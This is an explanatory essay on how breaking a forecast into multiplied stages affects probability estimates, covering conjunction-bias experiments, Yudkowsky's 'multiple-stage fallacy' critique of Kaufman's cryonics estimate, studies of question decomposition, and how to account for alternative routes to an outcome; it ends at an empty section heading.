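# How Breaking a Scenario into Stages Distorts Probability Estimates, and How to Build Stepwise Forecasts That Avoid It

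## What a stepwise probability model is and how intuition misjudges it

A stepwise probability model estimates how likely an outcome is from the events that would have to happen on the way to it. Engineers use such models to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Forecasters also use them for questions with little or no track record, such as whether a new technology will succeed or whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The forecaster lists the events, or stages, in order, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a multiplied estimate. A direct estimate instead gives a single probability for the outcome as a whole.

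### The arithmetic of chains and alternatives

Suppose a company wants to sell a new medical device. Its engineers must invent the device (A), its factory must make it cheaply (B), and a regulator must approve it (C). Going on sale is a conjunctive event, "A and B and C", because all three must happen. A disjunctive event, "A or B or C", happens if at least one of several things happens. The company's failure is disjunctive because it can fail at any one stage.

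The three stages are not separate gambles. Nobody can cheaply make a device that nobody has invented, so the number the forecaster needs for the second stage is a conditional probability: the probability of B supposing that A has happened, written P(B given A). By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the same step with C added gives the chain rule:

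P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If a device has a 0.60 chance of being invented, a 0.50 chance of being cheap to manufacture once it exists, and a 0.80 chance of being approved once it exists and is cheap to manufacture, multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.24 chance that it goes on sale. This rule is exact whether or not the stages influence one another. When the stages are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the others, the conditional probabilities equal the ordinary ones.

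For a disjunctive event the easy route runs through its opposite. At least one of the events happens unless every one of them fails, so for independent events:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

Here A, B and C could be three rival companies, each with a 0.24 chance of getting a device to market. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.56, if their outcomes are independent. If all three designs rely on the same untested battery, one company's failure makes it more likely that the other two will fail, and the chance that at least one succeeds is between 0.24 and 0.56.

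Engineers draw these structures as trees. An event tree runs forward from the first event and forks at each stage, with a conditional probability on every branch. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities along its path. For the single company, the tree has four endings, and their probabilities add up to 1.

| Ending | Path | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents the device | 0.40 | 0.40 |
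| The device works but costs too much to make | 0.60 × 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The device is cheap but the regulator refuses it | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The device goes on sale | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 0.24 |

A fault tree works backward from the failure at the top ("no device on sale") down to its causes. The three ways to fail join at an "or" gate, where any one input is enough. Further down, the tree may have an "and" gate, which needs all its inputs. For example, if the company can appeal against a refusal, the last stage fails only when the regulator refuses and the appeal fails too. According to *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984), the two diagrams serve different purposes, though people sometimes treat them as equivalent. Event trees are better, at least in theory, at handling sequence and continuity in time, while fault trees are most powerful for finding failure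 scenarios and simplifying them.

### Bets on a bag of marbles

None of this arithmetic is hard, but people who judge a chain by feel tend to miss in a consistent direction. The psychologist Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets, all of them on drawing red marbles from a bag:

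- one red marble in one draw, from a bag that is half red (probability 0.50);
- red seven times in a row, from a bag that is 90% red, with the marble going back after each draw (0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or 0.48);
- red at least once in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red (1 − 0.48, or 0.52).

Most people preferred the run of seven to the even bet, and the even bet to the "at least once" bet. In both comparisons they picked the less likely event.

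The two mistakes are closely related, because drawing no red in seven tries from the third bag is exactly as likely as drawing red seven times in a row from the second. Anyone who overestimates the chance that seven likely events all happen will, if consistent, underestimate the chance that at least one of them fails to happen. The margins in these bets are only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but very little about its size.

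Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust it too little. They had shown the effect by giving high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result upward, so those who started with small numbers gave lower estimates. In the marble bets, the natural starting point is the probability of a single draw, and people adjust too little whether they are moving down from 0.90 or up from 0.10.

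From this Tversky and Kahneman drew two practical inferences. The first is that planners will be too optimistic about finishing a new product, or finishing it on time, because development is a chain of stages that must all succeed. Ten stages at 0.90 each leave only a 0.35 chance of getting through all of them. The second is that people will underrate the risk of a nuclear reactor malfunctioning, because it malfunctions if any essential component fails. A machine with a thousand independent essential parts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, has a 0.63 chance of at least one failure. Both inferences are plausible, but they rest on the structure of the events, and the article has no data on how planners or reactor engineers actually judge these chances.

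### How large the error gets

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people to estimate probabilities instead of placing bets. Volunteers recruited through a University of Oregon student newspaper looked at drawings of three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black.

| Chance on each of three spinners | True chance of all three | Average estimate |
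|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The error grows as the chain gets less likely, from a factor of almost three in the top row to about forty in the bottom one. People judged single spinners quite accurately, so trouble reading the drawings does not explain the error. Wishful thinking does not explain it either, because adding an imaginary $100 prize made no reliable difference. In another version, the spinners stood for a landfill leaking chemicals, a person's exposure to them and an illness that followed. The estimates were much the same, whether the person at risk was the volunteer or a stranger. When Fischhoff reversed the task and asked people to colour in three blank spinners to give an overall chance of 0.25, they coloured about 0.40 of each, which multiplies out to only 0.064.

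A chain can never be more likely than its least likely stage. Fewer than a quarter of the people who judged the spinners and their numerical equivalents kept to that limit every time. The rest, at least once, rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. As in the marble bets, people underestimated the probability of disjunctions, where only one of several events has to happen. When asked for the chance that at least one of twelve single spinners would stop in the black, they said 0.67 on average, but their own estimates for the twelve implied 0.996.

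Forecasts, unlike spinners, concern events that happen once and whose probabilities can't be measured directly. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012), 39 people estimated the probabilities of two one-off events and of both happening together. The three estimates broke the rules of probability on 56% of trials, and every participant broke them at least once. This is weaker evidence for the bias than the spinner results, because inconsistent estimates aren't necessarily overestimates. The study is still relevant to stepwise models because violations were less common when people estimated the separate events first (51%) than when they began with the combination (62%).

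### Reading about chances and learning them

Most of these experiments put a problem on paper and ask for an answer. In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) argue that this format contributes a lot to people's poor performance. In 1967, a review of more than 160 experiments had concluded that probability theory was a reasonable first model of how people judge chances. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that view in 1974. Lejarraga and Hertwig coded the methods of 604 experiments from before and after the change. In the older work, 56% of experiments gave people feedback, and the median number of responses per participant was 77.5. In the four articles on which Tversky and Kahneman built their case, no experiment gave feedback and the median was three. Later research on conjunctions mostly used the same written format.

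How people learn the statistics can change their answers. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite an experiment on revising a probability given new evidence, in which adults answered correctly 18% of the time when they read the statistics and 79% of the time when they learned them by sampling cases. Conjunction problems showed the same pattern. Fischhoff's volunteers judged drawings of spinners and saw no spins.

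Experience does not always correct this error, however. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students in Basel learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching 40 draws from each, and then 40 more. The students' estimates for single boxes were close to unbiased on average. With practice, they got better at ranking pairs of draws from two boxes by likelihood, but their estimates for those pairs were still too high by 0.17 after the second round, compared with 0.18 after the first.

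Nilsson and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in how people combine the numbers. Many people, on this account, take a weighted average:

estimate = β × (smaller probability) + (1 − β) × (larger probability)

where β, the weight on the smaller probability, is between 0.5 and 1. With β at 0.8, the value the researchers used, boxes at 0.50 and 0.80 give 0.56, when the correct product is 0.40. An average can never fall below its smallest input, so this habit overrates every uncertain chain, however well the person knows the stages. It is a rival to anchoring, and it cannot be the whole explanation either. Three stages at 0.50 average to 0.50, and Fischhoff's volunteers said 0.34, so some of them were doing something closer to multiplying. A second experiment in Basel points the same way. Students who could see their own single-box estimates on the screen while judging the pairs were too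 high by 0.08 on average, against 0.20 for students who had to remember them, and only about half of the first group fitted the averaging formula better than the product rule.

One likely reason sampling helped much more in one case than in the other is that the Basel students watched one box at a time and never saw pairs of draws, so they experienced the individual stages but not the whole chain. Forecasters are often in the same position. Someone may have watched dozens of regulatory decisions and dozens of factory launches without ever seeing this kind of device go through the whole process. Lejarraga and Hertwig also note that people who learn from experience tend to act as if rare events matter less than they do, which could lead forecasters to underestimate the risk of a disaster.

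### Why both complaints can be right

This evidence suggests that people who judge a chain of events intuitively usually overestimate its probability. Critics of stepwise forecasts make the opposite complaint, that multiplying the probabilities of many stages gives an answer that is far too low. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Both claims can be true because they concern different procedures, judging the whole chain intuitively and multiplying estimates for its stages.

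In the experiments, people had good stage probabilities in front of them or in memory but combined them badly. Multiplying combines the stages correctly, so any error in a multiplied estimate comes from the list of stages or the probabilities assigned to them. Multiplying would have brought Fischhoff's volunteers close to the right answer because they could see how much of each spinner was black, but nobody can see the probability that a regulator will approve a device in the same way.

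A forecaster can make both errors on the same project. In an invented example, a project has five stages, each with a true conditional probability of 0.90, so its chance of success is 0.59. A forecaster who knows roughly how likely each stage is, but combines the probabilities by feel, estimates 0.75, which is too high. The same forecaster then builds a stepwise model, feels unsure about every stage, cautiously assigns each one 0.70, and multiplies them to get 0.17, which is much too low.

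The marble and spinner experiments also did not test direct estimates made without thinking about stages. Their participants knew the stages and could anchor on the stage probabilities or average them. Someone who only asks how often similar projects have succeeded has no such numbers to start from, so these experiments give no reason to expect that person's estimate to be too high.

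## Whether to break the question into stages

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an outcome directly, or divide the question into stages and multiply their probabilities. Dividing the question removes the error that Fischhoff's spinner volunteers made, because a calculator combines the probabilities. But the forecaster must estimate many more probabilities, and Yudkowsky thinks those estimates are so reliably wrong that nobody should use the method.

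### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky made the charge in a Facebook post in March 2016. Donald Trump was then the favourite for the Republican nomination, but the statistician Nate Silver had earlier multiplied the probabilities of six stages and given him a 2% chance of winning it. Yudkowsky attributes such misleadingly low estimates to three errors. Forecasters fail to condition properly, judging a late stage by the world as they know it now instead of a world in which every earlier stage has happened. They ignore other routes to the outcome, and so treat some stages as necessary when they aren't. They also give middling probabilities to stages that deserve very high ones, so a long enough list of stages can push the estimate for any outcome toward zero.

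Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and he advised readers to avoid this style of reasoning altogether. Arbital's later version of the argument, *Multiple stage fallacy*, calls the fallacy "purported" but quotes his verdict that the method is "doomed".

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman wanted to decide whether to pay about $300 a year for this. Acquaintances had put the chance of revival anywhere from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, without giving reasons. Kaufman valued guaranteed revival at about $10,000 a year, so signing up made sense only if the chance was better than 300 in 10,000,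 or about 1 in 33.

Kaufman then listed 31 things that could go wrong and guessed the probability of each, assuming nothing earlier on the list had. Subtracting each guess from 1 gives the chance of getting past that problem, and multiplying the 31 results gives the chance of revival. A copy on the discussion site LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work* (2011), preserves the numbers.

| Group | Risks listed | Two of the larger ones | Chance that something in the group goes wrong |
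|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | Freezing fails to preserve everything (0.50); the company makes a mistake (0.20) | 0.86 |
| Staying frozen | 7 | Everyone dies (0.30); the chosen company goes out of business (0.30) | 0.80 |
| Being revived | 10 | Nobody develops the technology to read the brain (0.50); reading it costs too much (0.40) | 0.93 |
| Anything else | 1 | | 0.05 |

The result was 1 in 567, far below the threshold. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. He said it failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones and ignored alternative routes "at great length", and that it invited middling probabilities as much as possible.

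Kaufman answered point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). The probabilities were conditional, as Kaufman had noted in a footnote to the original post. For instance, Kaufman had put only 0.05 on a simulated revival being too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. Kaufman saw one main path and no significant alternatives, and put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. Kaufman also denied being a motivated sceptic, and described wanting cryonics to work, fixing the threshold for signing up before building the model, and being ready to sign up if the estimate cleared it.

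The footnote refutes the claim that Kaufman multiplied the wrong kind of probability, but it doesn't show that the estimates fully accounted for success at earlier stages. Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a run of surprising successes and take in everything they would imply. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. On Kaufman's numbers, the chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen is only about 3%. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, in which case almost all of the revival risks would be lower.

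How much this matters depends on why the early stages looked unlikely. The long survival of cryonics companies would be strong evidence that someone will later pay for revivals, but good news about the chemistry of freezing would be only weak evidence of that.

The length of the list lowered the estimate less than the charge suggests. Eleven of the named risks had probabilities of 0.15 or more, and those eleven alone bring the chance of revival down to 1 in 56, already too low for Kaufman to sign up. The sixteen smaller named risks cut it by a further factor of 2.6, and the four catch-alls labelled "other" by a factor of almost four. However, the estimate is very sensitive to the large risks. If each of the eleven were half as likely, together they would leave a chance of 1 in 6. Most of their probabilities were rough guesses, so the estimate could be far off even if Kaufman's arithmetic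 is correct.

Kaufman had revised the model long before Yudkowsky's post, dropping some unlikely failures and most of the probability assigned to "other". *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) compares a separate estimate by Kaufman with those of five people who answered 24 questions together on a bus, each settling on a number before hearing the others. The six estimates of the overall chance of success ranged from 65% to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. Kaufman differed most from the others on one stage, whether current freezing methods lose something essential. Kaufman put the chance of that at 95%, swayed by a neuroscientist's comment about damage to synapses, while the other five gave answers between 0% and 60%. Replacing the 95% with the 33% that one of them gave would raise Kaufman's total to about 1 in 110.

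If the two people had only announced "65%" and "1 in 1,500", they would not have known what to argue about. By dividing the question into stages, they found that they disagreed about brain chemistry, and they could take that disagreement to experts. This is useful even if the overall estimate is inaccurate.

### Objections to the name

Kaufman's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had named a fallacy from only two examples. Nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work, so only the Trump forecast could be checked, and a single surprise cannot establish a bias. Kaufman wanted many more cases first, and offered one in the method's favour. Companies routinely estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the shares who pass each step toward a purchase, and in Kaufman's experience this works much better than guessing the final share. Kaufman gave no figures, and this is an easy case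 for the method because a company can count how many customers pass each step.

Other readers objected that the name could mean either that dividing a question into stages is a mistake or that people who do so often make certain mistakes. The first claim cannot be right as a matter of logic, because the chain rule is a theorem and errors can come only from how people use it. Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method therefore rests on the claim that people cannot supply good enough inputs, which experiments can test.

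Some informal evidence, however, supports breaking questions into stages. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, which entered teams of volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament, recalled in a comment on Kaufman's reply that the top forecasters used the method "all the time". Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, note that Tetlock and Gardner, who wrote about those forecasters, consider breaking questions down a key element of their success. But the best forecasters differ from others in many ways, so their use of the method does not by itself show that it helps.

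The technique that Gomez and colleagues describe under this heading also differs from a chain of stages. The forecaster picks some event C that bears on the outcome X, estimates X both with and without it, and combines the answers:

P(X) = P(C) × P(X given C) + P(not C) × P(X given not C)

A forecaster might estimate the chance that a government falls if it loses a coming vote and the chance that it falls if it wins, then average the two, weighting each by the probability of that result. The average always lies between the two estimates. Adding more cases doesn't systematically lower it, whereas every stage with a probability below 1 lowers a product. Success with splitting a question into cases is therefore weak evidence for multiplying ten stages.

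### Tests on quantities

Most of the evidence that dividing a question improves accuracy comes from estimates of quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students either a direct question or a set of easier ones. For example, to work out how many Americans dropped out of high school in 1969, students given the easier questions estimated the population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of students in high school and the percentage of high school students who dropped out. Multiplying the answers gave the total, much as in a stepwise model.

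The researchers scored each answer by how many times too large or too small it was. Dividing the question produced worse answers in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better answers in nine. It helped most with the quantities students knew least about. In one class group, the typical error for pounds of tobacco produced fell from a factor of 103 to a factor of 2.1. Dividing made almost no difference for the number of families in the country, which students could already guess fairly well.

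*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that the benefit has limits. The study gave 280 people ten problems and again compared direct estimates with estimates built from parts. Breaking the problem into parts improved accuracy on five of the six problems whose answers were in the millions or billions. For the annual number of car accidents, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. The article describes the overall gain as roughly 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

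Dividing the problem into parts made estimates worse for three of the four problems with small answers. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, the error rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part of that problem as much as about the whole, so splitting it gave them more chances to be wrong without making the questions easier.

The parts need to be easier to estimate than the whole because their errors combine. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four estimates, each typically off by 20%. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically off by about 40%. If all four estimates are 20% too low, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41 of the true value. Breaking the question into stages helps only if a direct estimate would have been further off than that. MacGregor (2001), in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*,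 a review of the method, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

These results apply only partly to probabilities. Dividing a problem helped people avoid estimating an enormous number, which they do badly. A forecaster who thinks a product has between a 20% and a 60% chance of reaching the market doesn't have that difficulty. Very rare events, such as a one-in-a-million accident, are more similar to the problems studied. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to struggle with tiny numbers too, but all of their extreme problems had large answers.

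### Tests on the probabilities of events

Far fewer experiments have tested whether dividing a question improves the probabilities people give to events. The one closest to a stepwise model is reported in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988). Its 36 participants forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. They estimated the probabilities of some combinations of events directly, and also gave the separate and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate the same estimates.

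The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance did not happen any closer to 70% of the time. They were also no better at separating events that happened from events that did not. Unlike the spinners, real events have parts whose probabilities are uncertain, and correct arithmetic cannot fix errors in those probabilities. The review *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) points out that recombining the parts magnifies any systematic error in them. It also suggests that the experimenters' way of dividing the questions may not have matched how participants thought about them, and recommends letting people choose their own divisions.

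*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports a more favourable result. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions with probabilities, either directly or by way of a related event. Using the related event made their answers more accurate, and more consistent when they took the questionnaire again. The researchers credit the combining step, which evened out random errors and made answers less extreme. This finding fits the weighted-average form of division, in which the other estimates dilute a bad one, but it offers little support for a long chain, because any bad estimate scales the whole result.

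More recently, Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people about three events that might happen within 30 days, including whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election. Participants first estimated the probability of each event directly. They then estimated how likely the decision-maker was to succeed, and how high that chance would have to be for him or her to act. Nearly 64% gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their answers about the parts, for example by thinking an election likely while believing May's chances were too poor for her to risk one. Showing people the parts rarely led them to resolve the conflict. One person's direct and divided estimates can therefore differ a great deal, but three events are too few to establish which kind is generally more accurate.

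Language models make larger tests possible. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about real events and checked the answers months later. On a subset, they tested breaking each question into sub-questions. This lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, a small but statistically significant improvement. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Bosse and colleagues present the improvement as a benefit of additional research effort, and looking up more facts could improve a forecast whether or not the forecaster multiplies any probabilities.

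None of these studies measured the bias that Yudkowsky alleges, and apparently nobody else has either. Measuring it would require comparing the average multiplied estimate with the share of events that happened, across a large set of multi-stage forecasts with known outcomes. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly finds only weak evidence for or against multiplying stages in yes-or-no forecasts. It proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, some divided into stages and some not, spending 20 minutes on each. That would be enough to detect a large bias, such as events given a 10% chance happening 30% of the time. Detecting a difference as small as the one in Bosse and colleagues' test would take far more forecasts.

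### When to divide

Until someone runs such a test, the choice has to depend on where the estimates for each stage would come from. Breaking the question into stages is worthwhile when the stages have their own evidence. The maker of a new medical device has no record of that device's whole path to market, but can look up how often regulators approve similar devices and can run trials of the manufacturing process. Stages also help when different people know about different parts of the question, as when an engineer can judge the manufacturing and a regulatory lawyer can judge the approval, but neither can judge the whole path.

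Breaking a question into stages adds no information when the stage probabilities are guesses derived from an overall estimate. Someone who already feels that a project has a 10% chance of success can assign 0.63 to each of five stages, and the product will be about 10%. The calculation then looks like support for the original hunch but only restates it. If the forecaster has neither an overall estimate nor evidence about the stages, the result will depend mostly on how many stages the forecaster lists.

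Evidence was available for only some of the stages on Kaufman's list. Death statistics bear on the chance of dying too suddenly to be frozen, and neuroscientists can judge whether freezing destroys synapses. But Kaufman's 0.30 chance that no one in the distant future will care to revive a stranger was only a guess. A forecaster in that position can keep the stages that have evidence and make one broad estimate for the rest, which avoids the false precision of multiplying separate guesses together.

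MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking a small group to estimate the whole and each part, then recombining the parts and comparing how widely the answers vary. If people agree more closely on the whole than on the parts or the recombined total, the direct estimate is preferable. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a group can share a bias, but wide disagreement about the parts is a good sign that dividing the question has not made it easier.

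## Listing the routes to the outcome

Yudkowsky criticized stepwise models partly because forecasters treat some stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them. To avoid this mistake, forecasters have to define the outcome exactly, then look for every way it could happen, before estimating any probabilities.

### Defining the outcome

A good definition of an outcome lets people who later know all the facts agree on whether it happened. "Cryonics works" is too vague for that. A frozen person might be physically revived, or a computer might simulate that person's brain. There are two routes to success if the simulation counts, and only one if it doesn't.

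Engineers have the same problem when they analyze how machines fail. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advises analysts to draw a boundary around the system before studying its failures. The boundary can be close to a telephone if the problem is that nobody can hear it ring at the far end of the house, but it has to be much further out if the problem is static on the line. The analysis also needs a time limit, because an owner who sells a car after two years should maintain it differently from one who means to run it as long as possible. Finally, the analysis needs a limit on detail, and for calculating a failure probability the handbook recommends stopping at parts whose failure data the analyst can obtain.

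A forecast needs limits, such as a place and a deadline. For example, the question might be whether farmers in a particular country will be able to legally buy a vaccine against a particular cattle disease by the end of 2035. The obvious route has three stages: a national laboratory develops a candidate vaccine, it passes field trials, and the government permits its sale.

The forecaster then asks of each stage whether the outcome could occur without it. Farmers could buy a vaccine even if the laboratory never developed one, because a foreign company might sell them its own. They could not legally buy any vaccine without the government's permission, so that stage is necessary, but only because the definition requires the purchase to be legal. Otherwise, smuggled vaccine would count too. A stage is safe to call necessary when a law, a physical limit or the definition itself rules out going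 around it, which is a much stronger reason than failing to think of an alternative.

### Adding a second route

Suppose each of the three stages has a conditional probability of 0.60. Their product is 0.216, which is the probability of the laboratory's route. It is the probability of the outcome only if no other route exists. Now suppose that in 15% of the cases where the laboratory's route fails, farmers can buy an imported vaccine instead. The first route fails with probability 1 − 0.216 = 0.784, so:

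P(outcome) = 0.216 + 0.784 × 0.15 = 0.334

The second route raises the estimate by more than half.

The 15% has to be conditional on the first route failing. If the forecaster adds the overall probabilities of the two routes, cases in which both succeed are counted twice. For example, an imported vaccine might be available in 15% of all cases, with the laboratory's vaccine also on sale in two thirds of those. Importing then adds only 5 percentage points, for a total of 0.266, whereas adding 0.216 and 0.15 gives 0.366. Overlap is common because the same conditions, such as a government keen on vaccination, often help both routes.

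Each further route enters the calculation in the same way, with a probability conditional on the failure of all earlier routes. Multiplying the probabilities of failure and subtracting the product from 1 is usually easiest. If a third route succeeds in 10% of the cases where the first two fail, the probability of the outcome is 1 − 0.784 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.40.

This calculation can produce the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, an estimate that is too high. A forecaster who thinks of 20 far-fetched routes and gives each a 5% chance, to avoid seeming overconfident, gets a total of 64%, even if every route should have been given less than 1%.

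### Why any detailed history looks improbable

*Project Cyclops*, NASA's 1971 design study for an array of radio telescopes to search for extraterrestrial civilisations, contains an early warning about missing routes. Life on Earth went through many steps before it produced anyone who could build a radio telescope, and each step had a probability below 1. The more closely scientists study that history, the more apparently independent steps they find, and the closer the product of the probabilities gets to zero. They may then conclude that civilisations elsewhere must be extremely rare, even though they have only added detail to their account of this one.

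The NASA team compared this reasoning to an old proof that everyone has only an infinitesimal chance of existing. A person's parents had to meet, as did every earlier couple in the family line. Each mating also had to produce one exact combination of chromosomes, which the team gave a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶, or 1 in 70 trillion. Multiplying these probabilities gives practically zero, yet the world is full of people. If other couples had met, other people would have been born, and life would have gone on much the same.

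Coin tosses show the same thing on a smaller scale. Any exact sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million. But 772,616 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences contain between 8 and 12 heads, so the probability of a result in that range is 0.74. Someone who gets 11 heads and multiplies 20 halves together has the correct probability for that exact sequence, but it is almost no help in judging how surprising 11 heads is. In the same way, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Earth's history estimates the chance of that particular history, when the question was about any history that ends with radio telescopes.

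This argument shows that the estimate from a single history is too low, but not by how much. The Cyclops team recognised that the answer depends on whether enough alternative routes exist. They argued that environments as varied as Earth's should be common, because all planets have a range of climates from pole to equator, most have seasons, and many have both seas and land. Such variety is a better reason to think that life has many places to start than to think that evolution has many ways of producing engineers.

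That later part of the path is harder to judge. In an exchange with Sagan (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr doubted that the search would succeed. He used a staged argument of the kind the Cyclops team had criticised, asking a series of questions that each narrowed the probability of success. He granted that even most sceptics are optimistic about the first question, whether life exists elsewhere. The record on Earth gives some hints about the later stages. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so there are several routes to it. Only one species has built a radio, which suggests fewer routes, but this evidence is weak because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following.

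### When other routes carry little weight

Kaufman left one other route, reviving the body itself, out of the cryonics estimate because its chance of success seemed to be below 0.1%. Adding the full 0.1% would raise Kaufman's total by more than half, from 1 in 567 (0.18%) to about 1 in 360. But Kaufman needed a chance of 1 in 33 to justify signing up, so leaving out the second route didn't affect that decision.

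To test whether an alternative route matters, a forecaster can work out where the main route could fail and which of those failures the alternative would avoid. For the cattle vaccine, the laboratory's route can end in four ways.

| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory finds no candidate | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| The candidate fails its field trials | 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.240 |
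| The government refuses permission | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.144 |
| The vaccine goes on sale | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.216 |

Appealing a refusal in court helps only in the third case, so it can add at most 0.144. Importing a vaccine avoids the first two failures, which have a combined probability of 0.64. But the imported vaccine also needs permission, and a government that refuses the laboratory's vaccine because other countries won't buy vaccinated cattle will refuse the imported one for the same reason. If the chance of permission is still 0.60, importing can add at most 0.64 × 0.60, or 0.384.

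A forecaster can safely leave out a route if adding this maximum would not change the decision. That is most likely when the main route usually fails at a stage that every other route shares. For example, if permission were the only serious obstacle, a dozen candidate vaccines would help farmers little more than one would. When forecasters disagree, it is often about whether a stage can be bypassed, as in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

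### The car that fails to start

These calculations only help with routes that the forecaster has thought of. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people notice when routes are missing. It used a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism), each listing specific causes, and a seventh for "all other problems".

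*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task. College students considered 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. They also gave the task to professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

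If people had fully allowed for the missing branches, the catch-all would have absorbed the share that those branches received in the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to the catch-all | Share if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
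| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students with incomplete trees moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share into the catch-all. They spread the rest over the branches they could still see, raising the battery's share, for example, from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also judged starting failures from all causes less likely. This is more worrying for a stepwise model, because leaving out routes can lower the estimate for the outcome itself.

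On the same incomplete tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which somewhat understates the difference in these figures. The groups of mechanics were small, however, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports a similar result: people who knew more about a subject adjusted better than others, though still not completely.

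These comparisons are between groups of people and don't use repair records of how often batteries fail. They therefore show that people react too little to missing branches, but not whether anyone's estimates were accurate.

People also judged a set of causes more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split its branch of the tree into two. Psychologists later included this effect in support theory, a general account of how descriptions change judged probabilities.

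### Why the catch-all stays too small

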